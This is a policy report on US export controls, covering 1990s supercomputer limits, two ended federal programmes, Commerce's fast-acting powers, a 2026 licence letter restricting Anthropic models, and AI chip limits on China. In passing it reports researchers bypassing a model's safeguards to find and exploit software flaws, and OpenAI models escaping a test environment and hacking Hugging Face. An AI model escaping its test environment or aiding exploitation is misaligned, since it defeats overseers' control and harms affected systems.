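In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. Twenty single-processor computers of 3,500 MTOPS each, none of which needed a licence, added up to 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit of 28,000. Researchers had already linked standard parts into clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, and a research centre in India, a tier 3 country, had its own cluster. GAO therefore called the whole system of controls ineffective in its 2000 review, and quoted a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory analysis according to which ignoring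 clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

Adding up the ratings overstates what a cluster can do, because its processors spend time waiting for data from one another. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. In October 2001 a Defense Department analysis concluded that clusters did not match single machines.

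GAO gave this difficulty more weight in 2002, when it objected that a higher limit would give countries of concern computers they had struggled to build themselves. The two reviews are hard to reconcile completely, because if clusters made the controls ineffective in 2000, loosening the controls in 2002 should have done little harm. Most likely, the limits caused weapons programmes some delay and inconvenience but could not keep fast computing from them. This had some value, but neither GAO nor the administration estimated how much.

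### How long a new limit lasted

The civilian limit rose from 7,000 MTOPS in January 1996 to 190,000 in January 2002, a factor of about 27 in 72 months. To find the doubling time, divide the months by the number of doublings:

72 / log₂(190,000 / 7,000) = 72 / 4.76 ≈ 15 months.

Ordinary machines passed the 1996 limit in less than four years. According to GAO's 1999 figures, a server with eight Intel Pentium III Xeon processors reached 8,983 MTOPS by October 1999. By the same month, a single AMD desktop processor had passed the lower limit for military buyers, reaching 2,130 MTOPS.

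Later limits had much less headroom. Officials set the 12,300 limit in July 1999 to match an eight-processor server that they expected a year later, with a rating of 12,251. They set the 28,000 limit in August 2000 just above a 26,000 MTOPS machine expected early in 2001. If the speed of ordinary machines doubles every 15 months, a limit that starts at h times their speed lasts

15 × log₂(h) months.

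With h at 28,000/26,000, or 1.08, the limit lasts less than two months after the new machine arrives. To last three years, it would have to start at 5.3 times the speed of ordinary machines. The same calculation applies to any fixed limit on computing, including limits on total processing performance (the speed measure in today's AI chip controls) and the training-compute thresholds in AI laws.

A high limit lasts longer but exempts more machines from control at the start. The 190,000 limit lasted four years, longer than any other since 1996, partly because small mass-produced servers took longer to reach it than forecast. In May 2006, commenting on GAO's next review, the Defense Department still expected them to pass 190,000 "soon".

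### The new measure of 2006

By 2000 officials and manufacturers thought MTOPS was a poor measure. It did not measure how fast a computer moved data between its parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) explained that the formula also counted simple video and sound operations that cheap processors performed well, and that counting them could double the processors' apparent scientific power. The formula therefore rated groups of cheap processors as equal to vector supercomputers, specialised machines that apply one instruction to many numbers at once and are more useful for weapons research.

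The United States and its Wassenaar partners agreed on a replacement measure in December 2005. It counts only high-precision arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second (teraflops), and multiplies each processor's peak speed by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, equivalent to a peak speed of 0.83 teraflops for a vector machine and 2.5 teraflops for a machine with ordinary processors.

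The new measure did not stop buyers from building clusters. The bureau cited China's own clusters as a reason to set the limit as high as 0.75, and aimed the control at specialised machines that only American and Japanese firms made. The Defense Department acknowledged that controls could "only limit access to the most efficient and reliable computers". Officials had not stated the controls' purpose so clearly before, and this aim was more realistic than keeping fast computing away from weapons programmes altogether.

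Officials still could not show why they had chosen a limit of 0.75. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold Does Not Fully* (2006) finds no record of how they got from their data to that number. Under the new limit, 28 of the 29 computers that Commerce had licensed for export since the 2002 increase would no longer need a licence. The department replied that it had relied on the Top500, a public list of the world's fastest computers, and that manufacturers would harm their reputations if they exaggerated. That is a fair defence of the data, but it does not explain the choice of limit.

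### Why presidents could loosen these limits

The case is strong evidence that the United States can loosen a security control, even one that covers China and Russia. Loosening this one was easier because the Cold War had ended and the computer industry had a large and organised interest in each increase, whereas importers had almost nothing to gain from releasing Russia from Jackson–Vanik. It also helped that chip speeds were public and easy to compare with the limits, and that a new limit took effect unless Congress blocked it.

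Limits changed much less where exporters had no market to win. According to the 2002 Commerce chapter, the limit for tier 4 countries was still 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386, a processor from the 1980s. When the bureau rewrote its rules in 2006, it found that officials had "repeatedly overlooked" a 500 MTOPS figure in a section on licence processing while they raised the main limits.

Congress did not remove its own rule either. In January 2001 Clinton said he supported ending the computer controls but had to keep them because of the 1997 statute, and he advised the next administration to seek its repeal. The House rejected repeal in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207. The statute also required officials to check on exported computers after delivery, and by January 2002 they had a backlog of about 700 checks, including some on machines too slow to need control any longer.

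The rule's main weakness was that a poor report had no consequences. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) finds the 85,000 limit inadequately justified. GAO reached the same conclusion about the increases before and after it, but the limit rose on schedule each time. In 2002 GAO suggested that Congress require full compliance before any further change. That could have frozen the limits indefinitely, because the Defense Department considered a complete list of military uses impossible. If Congress had required full compliance from 1997, exporters might still have been notifying the government in 2004 about almost every desktop computer they sold to China. A requirement to state one purpose for the control and show how the new limit served it would have been easier to meet and more useful to Congress.

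## The Synthetic Fuels Corporation and the Strategic Computing Initiative: two urgent programmes that ended

Presidents raised the limits on computer exports many times but never abolished them. Two earlier American programmes, also based on urgent forecasts, did end. Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to turn coal and shale into substitutes for oil and gas, because it expected oil to stay scarce and expensive. It closed the corporation in 1986, after prices had fallen. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency began the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year attempt to build intelligent machines, partly in response to a Japanese computer project. The initiative cost about $1 billion, but by the early 1990s the agency had quietly moved the money to another goal. Both programmes needed federal money at a time of large deficits, which made them easier to end than an export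 control.

### The forecast behind the Synthetic Fuels Corporation

The Iranian revolution of 1979 brought petrol shortages and the second oil shock in about six years. Congress responded with the *Energy Security Act* (1980), which created a federal corporation to help private companies build synthetic fuel plants. The Act set production targets equivalent to 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987 and about 2 million by 1992. The Heritage Foundation's *Salvaging the Synthetic Fuels Corporation* traces this urgency to an assumption that the world would soon run out of oil. Congress planned for $88 billion of support, with just under $20 billion available immediately.

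The energy economist Hans Landsberg called the first target, set for 1987, "wholly unrealistic" in *The Death of Synfuels*, an early 1986 article in the magazine Resources. A plant making 50,000 barrels a day would have cost $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion, used about 7 million tons of coal a year and relied on untested technology. The target required ten such plants, and nobody had built one. An earlier article in the magazine, *Synfuels* (1983), counted only two large plants under construction at the start of 1983. Together they could make the equivalent of 32,000 barrels a day, about 6% of the target, and both had received federal help before the corporation existed.

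### How Congress closed the corporation

Oil prices began to soften in mid-1982, and companies dropped their projects. The *Report of The Committee On Synthetic Fuels* (1984) attributes the loss of interest to falling prices and plentiful supplies in 1983. The corporation had begun under President Carter, and the Congressional Research Service (1983) reported that the Reagan administration did not intend to ask for more than the $14.9 billion then available. According to EBSCO's *Synthetic Fuels Corporation*, Congress took back $7.2 billion in 1984 and dropped the production targets.

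In June 1985 the corporation's closure was still uncertain. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that the Senate had opposed abolition and that the House majority leader, Jim Wright of Texas, had defeated earlier attempts. But the corporation had achieved little in five years, and its critics complained of high administrative costs. Environmentalists, who feared pollution from coal and shale plants, joined fiscal conservatives that year in trying to cancel its remaining funding, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *1985 Scorecard Vote* (1985). Reagan signed the closure into law in December. A further law, reprinted in the U.S. Code, barred the corporation from making new awards as of 7 April 1986.

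The 1980 Act had a sunset clause that would have ended the corporation on 30 September 1997. A president could end it sooner, but "in no event" before September 1992. This minimum term could not bind a later Congress, which closed the corporation more than six years before that date.

### What outlived the corporation

Closing the corporation was cheap because it had mostly promised price guarantees, which cost the government nothing until a plant produced fuel. Landsberg lists guarantees of $120 million for the Cool Water plant in California, $620 million for a Dow plant in Louisiana and $400 million for Unocal's shale plant in Colorado, a guarantee the Energy Department had granted and the corporation administered. The three total $1.14 billion, less than 6% of the first $20 billion. Unocal's plant had serious technical problems, so much of its guarantee might never have to be paid. The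 Treasury took over the legally binding promises.

The Great Plains plant in North Dakota, which turned coal into gas, was much harder to abandon. The Energy Department had guaranteed a $1.5 billion loan for it. The plant began commercial production in late 1984, but its private owners judged it could not survive without more aid. They withdrew when the department refused to restructure the guarantee, and in the autumn of 1985 the government took over a plant whose gas cost far more than the market price. The government ran the plant while looking for a buyer, and in 1988 sold it to a subsidiary of Basin Electric, a power cooperative, which kept it running for decades.

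The loan guarantee exposed taxpayers to a loss as soon as the owners had borrowed and spent the money, whether or not the forecast of high oil prices came true, while the price guarantees left most of the risk with the companies. This difference also matters for governments backing compute projects today.

### The dated goals of Strategic Computing

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) set out the second programme in *Strategic Computing* (1983), which argued that recent advances in chips, parallel computers and expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human experts) had brought machine intelligence within reach. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, also appealed to congressional worries about Japan's Fifth Generation project, according to Roland and Shiman's history of the programme, *Strategic Computing* (2002). The Japanese government had begun this ten-year project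 in 1982 to build parallel computers that could reason with logical rules.

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to fund research broadly and see which uses became possible. Cooper thought Congress would not pay for that, so the plan promised three military applications and gave dates for the abilities they needed. Because the dates were partly meant to win funding, they are weaker evidence of what DARPA's own researchers expected. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes how officials polled researchers about realistic goals for the vehicle, found the answers too cautious and added about 20%. The researchers objected, and the two sides compromised.

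| Goal in the 1983 plan | Result |
|---|---|
| A vehicle that could drive itself up to 50 km across country, at speeds of up to 60 km/h, and scout for targets | It reached 20 km/h on a test track in 1986 and drove across open country in 1987. DARPA cancelled it in April 1988 |
| A "pilot's associate" that would talk with a fighter pilot, monitor the aircraft and advise on tactics | In March 1988 it needed 180 minutes to do the computing for a 30-minute simulated flight. It never entered service |
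| A battle management system to help naval commanders plan | By 1987 the Pacific Fleet was using a version that cut some tasks from 15 hours to 90 minutes |
| Recognition of 10,000 spoken words from any speaker by 1992 | Researchers met or exceeded the programme's speech goals |
| Machine vision good enough for reconnaissance in changing surroundings by 1992 | Researchers did not reach it |

Vision was the hardest part because small changes in light or shadow could make the vehicle behave differently from one day to the next. One program for avoiding obstacles worked on the demonstration roads but failed in a car park.

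DARPA estimated that the vehicle's vision would need a trillion operations a second, while affordable machines managed fewer than 100 million. It expected the speed of ordinary single-processor computers to grow by 20% to 30% a year at most. At those rates, closing a 10,000-fold gap takes

log(10,000) / log(1.3) ≈ 35 years, or log(10,000) / log(1.2) ≈ 51 years.

The 1992 date therefore depended on both a breakthrough in parallel computing and software that could use it. DARPA achieved much of the breakthrough, but the software lagged badly.

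### How DARPA cut and redirected the programme

The plan budgeted $50 million for 1984, $95 million for 1985 and $150 million for 1986, and left later funding "to be determined by program progress". But the largest cut had little to do with progress. In December 1985, the same month he approved the end of the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, Reagan signed the Gramm–Rudman–Hollings Act, which required automatic spending cuts to reduce the deficit. He exempted his missile defence programme, so other military research had to absorb its share. Strategic Computing had only $104 million to spend in 1986 after Congress also reserved $12 million for a university computing centre. Carnegie Mellon University, for example, bought one experimental vehicle instead of five. Funding peaked at $132 million in 1988.

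DARPA's leaders had also changed. Cooper and Kahn both left in 1985, and the agency's next leaders cared more about other projects. In 1987 DARPA spent $100 million on a proposed aircraft that would fly into the stratosphere, almost as much as the $102 million it gave Strategic Computing.

The vehicle did get a proper review. In November 1987 a panel of officials and researchers discussed its next phase, and Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon criticised the project as "too much demo-driven". The contractor, Martin Marietta, was collecting existing techniques to pass the next public demonstration when it should have been testing new ones. DARPA dropped the milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed, but few researchers used it, and it cost $3 million to $4 million a year. The Army had never asked for a robot vehicle. DARPA cancelled the project days after its main supporter in the agency,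 Clinton Kelly, had left.

The wider programme did not end as clearly. In the late 1980s DARPA considered a second attempt at machine intelligence, but chose to build faster computers for large scientific problems, an effort called high-performance computing. Money kept flowing through the Strategic Computing budget line after the original goal had faded. The General Accounting Office noticed the switch in 1993, but Roland and Shiman write that Congress never called for an accounting. DARPA therefore abandoned the forecast without having to publicly explain why it had been wrong.

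### Whether anyone reviewed the forecasts

The oil price gave Congress a public indicator that was hard to dispute. It was also a good test of whether synthetic fuel could compete at the time, and companies with their own money at stake had already acted on it. But a low price in 1985 did not show whether oil would be scarce in 2000, and possible future scarcity was the better argument for a long programme. Congress reacted to the failed short-term forecast, the deficit and the corporation's poor management without resolving the long-term question.

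Strategic Computing had no comparable indicator, even though its plan contained dated goals that anyone could have checked. The 1986 budget cuts hit the whole AI programme, including speech research, which was going well. The Japanese threat turned out to be smaller than Congress had feared. Roland and Shiman judge that the Fifth Generation project was on the wrong path before the United States responded, and that the American lead in AI and software engineering grew over the decade. But the smaller threat cannot explain the 1986 cuts, because the Japanese project still had years to run.

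The corporation therefore ended partly because events had disproved its forecast, while Strategic Computing faded mainly because money and attention moved elsewhere.

### What made an ending possible

The most important condition was probably that both programmes appeared in the federal budget. Legislators who wanted to reduce the deficit had a reason to cut them, whatever they thought of the forecasts. An export control costs the Treasury very little, so a deficit gives Congress no reason to review it.

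Only Strategic Computing depended directly on yearly appropriations, so its leaders had to defend its budget each year. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation had received billions in advance, and Congress had to vote to take the money back. It could do so because the corporation had committed so little of it.

Few firms depended on either programme for their survival. The large oil companies had mostly left synthetic fuels by the time Congress voted. Strategic Computing supported some small companies that later struggled, including Thinking Machines, which made parallel computers and eventually stopped selling hardware. But many university researchers could move to the new computing programme, so they had less reason to fight for the old one.

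A change of administration helped but was not enough by itself. Reagan had been president for almost five years when he signed the bill to close the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, and he was president when Strategic Computing began. The departure of individual supporters seems to have mattered more at DARPA.

These two cases show that programmes built on urgent forecasts can end. They do not show how often this happens, because they were chosen as examples of programmes that ended.

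### Whether the programmes stopped too early

Landsberg thought that abolishing the corporation "could prove unwise". He expected oil prices to rise again and coal conversion to become cheaper with experience, and he wanted a new programme that had realistic goals and concentrated on learning. Oil prices did rise again, passing $100 a barrel in 2008. In 2007, a former executive of the corporation argued in the Wall Street Journal that it had met a significant part of its mandate at a reasonable cost. The Institute for Energy Research, a free-market group, disputes this and cites the economist James Bennett, who writes that cost-benefit studies were repeatedly unfavourable to the corporation.

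The return of high prices does not show that Congress should have kept the original programme. If the corporation had met its 1987 target of 500,000 barrels a day, and its fuel had cost $30 a barrel more than oil, price guarantees would have cost about $5.5 billion a year, or roughly $100 billion by 2005. When prices rose, American companies greatly increased oil production by drilling in shale formations, without the coal plants the corporation had planned. Landsberg's smaller research programme is easier to defend, since it would have kept synthetic fuels available as an option at a fraction of that cost.

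The case for Strategic Computing looks better in hindsight. Speech recognition is now an ordinary product, and the National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) credits the cancelled vehicle with the next major advance in autonomous outdoor driving. DARPA later added a logistics planner to the programme, and by some accounts its use in the 1991 Gulf War repaid everything the programme had spent on AI.

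But the research continued after DARPA cancelled the vehicle. Carnegie Mellon kept developing its own self-driving vehicles, and DARPA returned to the problem in 2004 with a prize race across the Mojave Desert. No vehicle finished that year, but five completed a course of more than 200 km in 2005, thirteen years after the 1983 plan's target date for its most advanced vision goal.

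## How the US Commerce Department changes an export control quickly

The executive can change an export control within days, whereas closing the Synthetic Fuels Corporation took an act of Congress. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from most of the rulemaking procedure that other agencies follow. BIS can therefore impose, suspend or lift a control without first publishing any evidence. In June 2026 the department restricted two AI models with a private letter and lifted the restriction 18 days later. These powers let officials respond as quickly to lobbying or a trade negotiation as to news about AI progress.

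### The exemption from ordinary rule-making

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and responds to the main ones in the final rule. It then waits at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. Section 1762 of the 2018 Act frees BIS from all these steps. BIS often issues an interim final rule, which takes effect before officials consider public comments and can stay in force indefinitely. BIS issued the first AI chip controls as an interim final rule in October 2022.

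Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a recent rule that took effect three days after BIS filed it on 16 November 2026. The rule covers foreign data centres that rent out advanced American chips, and it extends licence requirements for such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Other parts of the government sometimes write BIS's rules. According to the BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), this one was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president.

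### The main instruments

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a company to get a licence for a particular export by sending it an is-informed letter. BIS has sent these letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, including Nvidia in 2025 about its H20 chip. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the government does not publish the letters, but public restrictions often follow them. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that a letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

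The Entity List names foreign companies and other organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. A committee of officials from several departments can add a name by majority vote, but can remove one only by unanimous vote. A single department can therefore keep a company on the list even if all the others want to remove it.

BIS can also loosen or tighten a control without changing which goods it covers. One way is to change its licence review policy, which sets how officials treat applications, for example whether they presume a refusal or judge each case on its merits. In January 2026 BIS opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China by changing this policy. Another way is to change licence exceptions, which let exporters ship controlled goods without applying for a licence if they meet stated conditions.

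| Instrument | Who decides | When it takes effect | Whether the public sees it | How officials undo it | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim final rule | BIS, sometimes on instructions from the White House or Treasury | On publication or within days | Yes | Another rule | None, unless the rule sets one |
| Is-informed letter | BIS or the commerce secretary | On receipt, or at a deadline in the letter | Only if someone discloses it | Another letter or a rule | Usually none |
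| Entity List entry | Committee from several departments, by majority | On publication | Yes | Unanimous committee vote, then a rule | None |
| Licence review policy | BIS, by rule | On publication | Yes, but not decisions on individual licences | Another rule | Usually none |
| Licence exception | BIS, by rule | On publication | Yes | Another rule, or suspension without notice | Usually none |
| Temporary "0Y521" entry | Commerce, if Defense and State agree | On publication | Yes | Expiry, or a move to a permanent entry | One year, with extensions |
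| Dated suspension of a rule | BIS, by rule | On the stated date | Yes | Another rule, or expiry | Yes, after which the control returns |

### A temporary control on satellite-image software

BIS created the 0Y521 series in 2012 for sensitive goods that its control list did not yet cover. It set out the series in *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2012). The procedure has built-in deadlines:

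1. The Commerce Department, with the agreement of Defense and State, determines that a product may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy justifies a control.
2. BIS publishes an entry for the product. For the next year, exporters need a licence to send it anywhere except Canada.
3. BIS can extend the entry twice, by a year each time, if the United States has asked its partners in an international export-control group to control the product too.
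4. After three years, the entry can continue only if the under secretary who heads BIS determines that an extension is in the national interest. BIS must publish that decision.
5. If BIS neither extends the entry nor moves the product to a permanent one, the product becomes "EAR99". Exporters can send EAR99 goods to most destinations without a licence.

On 6 January 2020 BIS used the series to control software that trains neural networks to recognise objects, such as vehicles and houses, in satellite images and similar data. *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) limited the control to programs with all four of these features: a graphical interface for picking out examples of an object; a step that standardised the examples' scale, colour and rotation; a way to train a network on them; and a way to find the object in new images by matching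 its rotational pattern. BIS wanted the control to apply immediately, so it invited comments only afterwards.

Within the first year, the United States proposed the control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which had also coordinated limits on fast computers. The pandemic kept the group from holding formal meetings in 2020, and BIS extended the entry in January 2021. *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) extended it again, to 6 January 2023, because the group's talks in 2021 were too limited to settle the matter.

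The control then appears to have lapsed. BIS's table of temporary entries, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, still says the software becomes EAR99 on 6 January 2023. The table's amendment history ends in January 2022 and does not suggest that BIS moved the software to a permanent entry. BIS has not deleted the expired entry. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, a copy of the table last checked in June 2026, still includes it, along with an entry for an epoxy that hides components from X-rays, whose control was due to end in November 2016.

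This expiry date ended the control, which the one in the Export Administration Act had failed to do, even though one official could have kept the control in force by making a determination. The stakes were much lower, because the lapse released only one narrow kind of software, not all dual-use trade. Requiring a proposal to other countries was also sensible, given the problem of foreign availability.

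But the lapse is weak evidence that officials learned anything about the software. BIS had to publish its extensions but did not have to explain an expiry. Officials may have decided that the software no longer mattered, or they may just have let the date pass.

### The suspended rule on companies owned by listed firms

A company on the Entity List could once avoid some restrictions by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed ones. BIS adds the listed owners' shares together, so exporters need a licence to supply a company that is 30% owned by one listed firm and 20% owned by another.

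The rule was in force for only 42 days, from 29 September to 9 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced its suspension in a television interview on 30 October, before BIS had acted, according to ArentFox Schiff (2025). The suspension was part of a trade truce in which China agreed, in return, to suspend the rare earth controls it had announced on 9 October (Squire Patton Boggs, *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, 2025). The suspension nevertheless covered companies from every country (Thompson Hine, *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule*, 2025).

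BIS implemented the bargain through *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). The ownership rule would return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless BIS extended the suspension. Until then, BIS would keep evaluating the security and foreign policy interests involved. It expected 245 fewer licence applications during the year.

The ownership rule did not return on that date. On 23 September 2026, after meeting China's vice premier, Bessent announced that the truce would last until 10 January 2027, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). BIS filed a matching extension on 5 November. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives no reason for the extension and no results from the promised evaluation. BIS states that it did not consider the public comments on the ownership rule, by then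 more than a year old. China extended its own concessions, including waivers of its controls on certain critical minerals, to the same date. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reports that Bessent had said the extra time would let the two sides "see what we can do on the economic front".

Unlike a sunset clause, this date would have brought a control back if nobody acted, which gave China a reason to keep its side of the bargain. The exchange may well have been worth it, since American manufacturers depend on Chinese rare earths. But the deadline had no connection with the purpose of the ownership rule. The rule will return if the truce collapses in January and could stay suspended if the truce holds, regardless of how much listed companies are using subsidiaries to get around the controls.

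### The letter to Anthropic

On the evening of Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its newest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

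Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws and write code to exploit them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

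The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in countries such as China and Russia, but restricted access for all foreigners and did not explain which of those uses the models enabled. Using a model remotely may not count as an export either, because the user receives answers but not the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. BIS had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

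The government could reply that a rival who collects enough of a model's answers can use them to train a similar model. The Harvard essay is sceptical of this argument, because BIS does not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export of its source code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the code from the program.

The department lifted the restriction in two stages. On 26 June it allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 and exempted the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic had negotiated instead of suing (HSF Kramer, 2026). The company added a filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases,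 and agreed to give the government access to future frontier models before release.

Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", but did not say which circumstances would justify this. So the licence requirement ended quickly, but the government kept its new influence over Anthropic's releases. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce".

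### Speed and published reasons

There are good arguments for imposing a control before explaining it. If BIS announced a chip control 60 days in advance, Chinese buyers would stock up before it took effect. A dangerous AI model could also do harm while officials were reading public comments. Some of the evidence may be secret. But these arguments seldom justify more than a delay in giving reasons. Once a control is in effect, BIS could usually publish at least what the control is meant to prevent and what would lead officials to lift it.

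Without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell what officials were responding to. At the July hearing, a member of Congress asked Kessler about a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter to Anthropic. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report, but he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's evaluation of the risks. The public had no government assessment to check his account against, though he may be right. Amazon's warning may also have been useful evidence, since its researchers had tested the model.

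Secrecy also makes it hard to know whether officials treat similar companies alike. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Spencer Fane considers this a more serious kind of incident than the one involving Fable 5, but mentions no export control on OpenAI in response. BIS could still have sent a letter that nobody disclosed. In August, five senators asked the administration what standards it used to restrict a model and how a company could challenge a restriction.

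The 0Y521 series shows that a control can take effect immediately and still have some safeguards. BIS had no permanent entry for model weights because in May 2025 it had withdrawn the Biden-era rule that would have created one. A temporary 0Y521 entry could have covered the weights. Defense and State would have had to agree to it, the public would have seen it, and it would have expired after a year unless extended. But it would not have settled whether remote use counts as an export, and Commerce might have needed more than a day to get the other departments' agreement.

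### Weak court review and limited staff

Courts provide only a weak check on these decisions. Section 1762 also exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, under which judges can set aside an agency's action as arbitrary. A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act, and BIS has a procedure for protecting secret information while a court reviews its actions. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over the Anthropic letter on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. Many exporters that need future licences will prefer negotiating to suing, so that they stay on good terms with BIS.

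BIS has limited capacity to check whether its controls still make sense. In 2002 the Commerce Department told auditors that it lacked the resources to assess foreign supplies of fast computers. In 2026 Kessler said that assessing AI models was the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. BIS asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, but enforcement mainly means catching violations, so the increase would not necessarily pay for reviews of old rules. Representative Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies instead of funding more enforcement.

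Staff shortages cannot explain every delay. S&P Global cites a Center for Strategic and International Studies finding that, by July 2026, BIS had added no one to the Entity List since October 2025, its longest gap since 2008. The gap began around the time of the trade truce with China, so officials may have held back to protect the negotiations. Kessler gave the committee another reason for restraint when he said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

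## US limits on AI chip sales to China, 2022 to 2026: tightened, withdrawn and loosened

Between October 2022 and November 2026, BIS repeatedly tightened its limits on AI chip sales to China. It also loosened them twice and withdrew a worldwide rule two days before companies had to comply. The fastest chip China could legally buy became much slower, then fast again, while the controls expanded to more countries and kinds of transaction. BIS tightened the limits mostly in response to workarounds and loosened them mostly for reasons of sales and diplomacy. It did not justify any of the changes with an AI timeline or say what evidence would end the controls.

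### The October 2022 rule

The first limits came in private notices that the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD received in late August 2022, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). A public rule followed on 7 October. It required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip scored at least 4,800 on a measure of computing speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training AI, met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and a data exchange rate of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

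The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave military reasons for its chip controls. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) argues that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own people. As evidence, BIS cited 28 Chinese organisations already on its Entity List, including four it linked to supercomputers believed to be used in nuclear weapons work. It also cited an American intelligence forecast that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. BIS listed AI as one of several uses of fast computers. Excitement over chatbots cannot explain the rule, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after BIS issued it.

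Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had described a broader aim in a speech that September. He said the United States had once aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now wanted as large a lead as possible. An aim like that gives officials no point at which to stop.

### Total processing performance and the October 2023 rewrite

Nvidia soon designed two chips for China that exceeded the limit on computing speed but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second, so they needed no licence. One of them, the H800, computed as fast as the H100, Nvidia's best chip at the time. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

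BIS closed this gap in October 2023. It dropped the data-exchange test and adopted two measures:

total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

performance density = TPP / chip area in square millimetres

Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Multiplying by it stops a chip from scoring higher just because it uses shorter, less precise numbers. Density matters because buyers could otherwise combine many small chips, each below the speed limit, into a powerful system, as they did with ordinary computers in the 1990s.

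Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, shows how the measures work. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second on a chip of about 814 square millimetres:

TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368

performance density = 2,368 / 814 ≈ 2.9

Under the 2023 rule, BIS would normally refuse a licence for China if a data-centre chip had a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. A lower band began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Exporters could sell chips in this band if they notified BIS and it did not object. The H20 fell just below the lower band because its TPP was 1% under 2,400 and its density was 9% under 3.2. The H800 had a TPP of about 15,800, far above the 4,800 threshold.

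Neither measure counted memory speed, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's. Fast memory matters most when a trained model is answering users. Nvidia had therefore reduced the performance that BIS measured but kept the fast memory that Chinese companies wanted.

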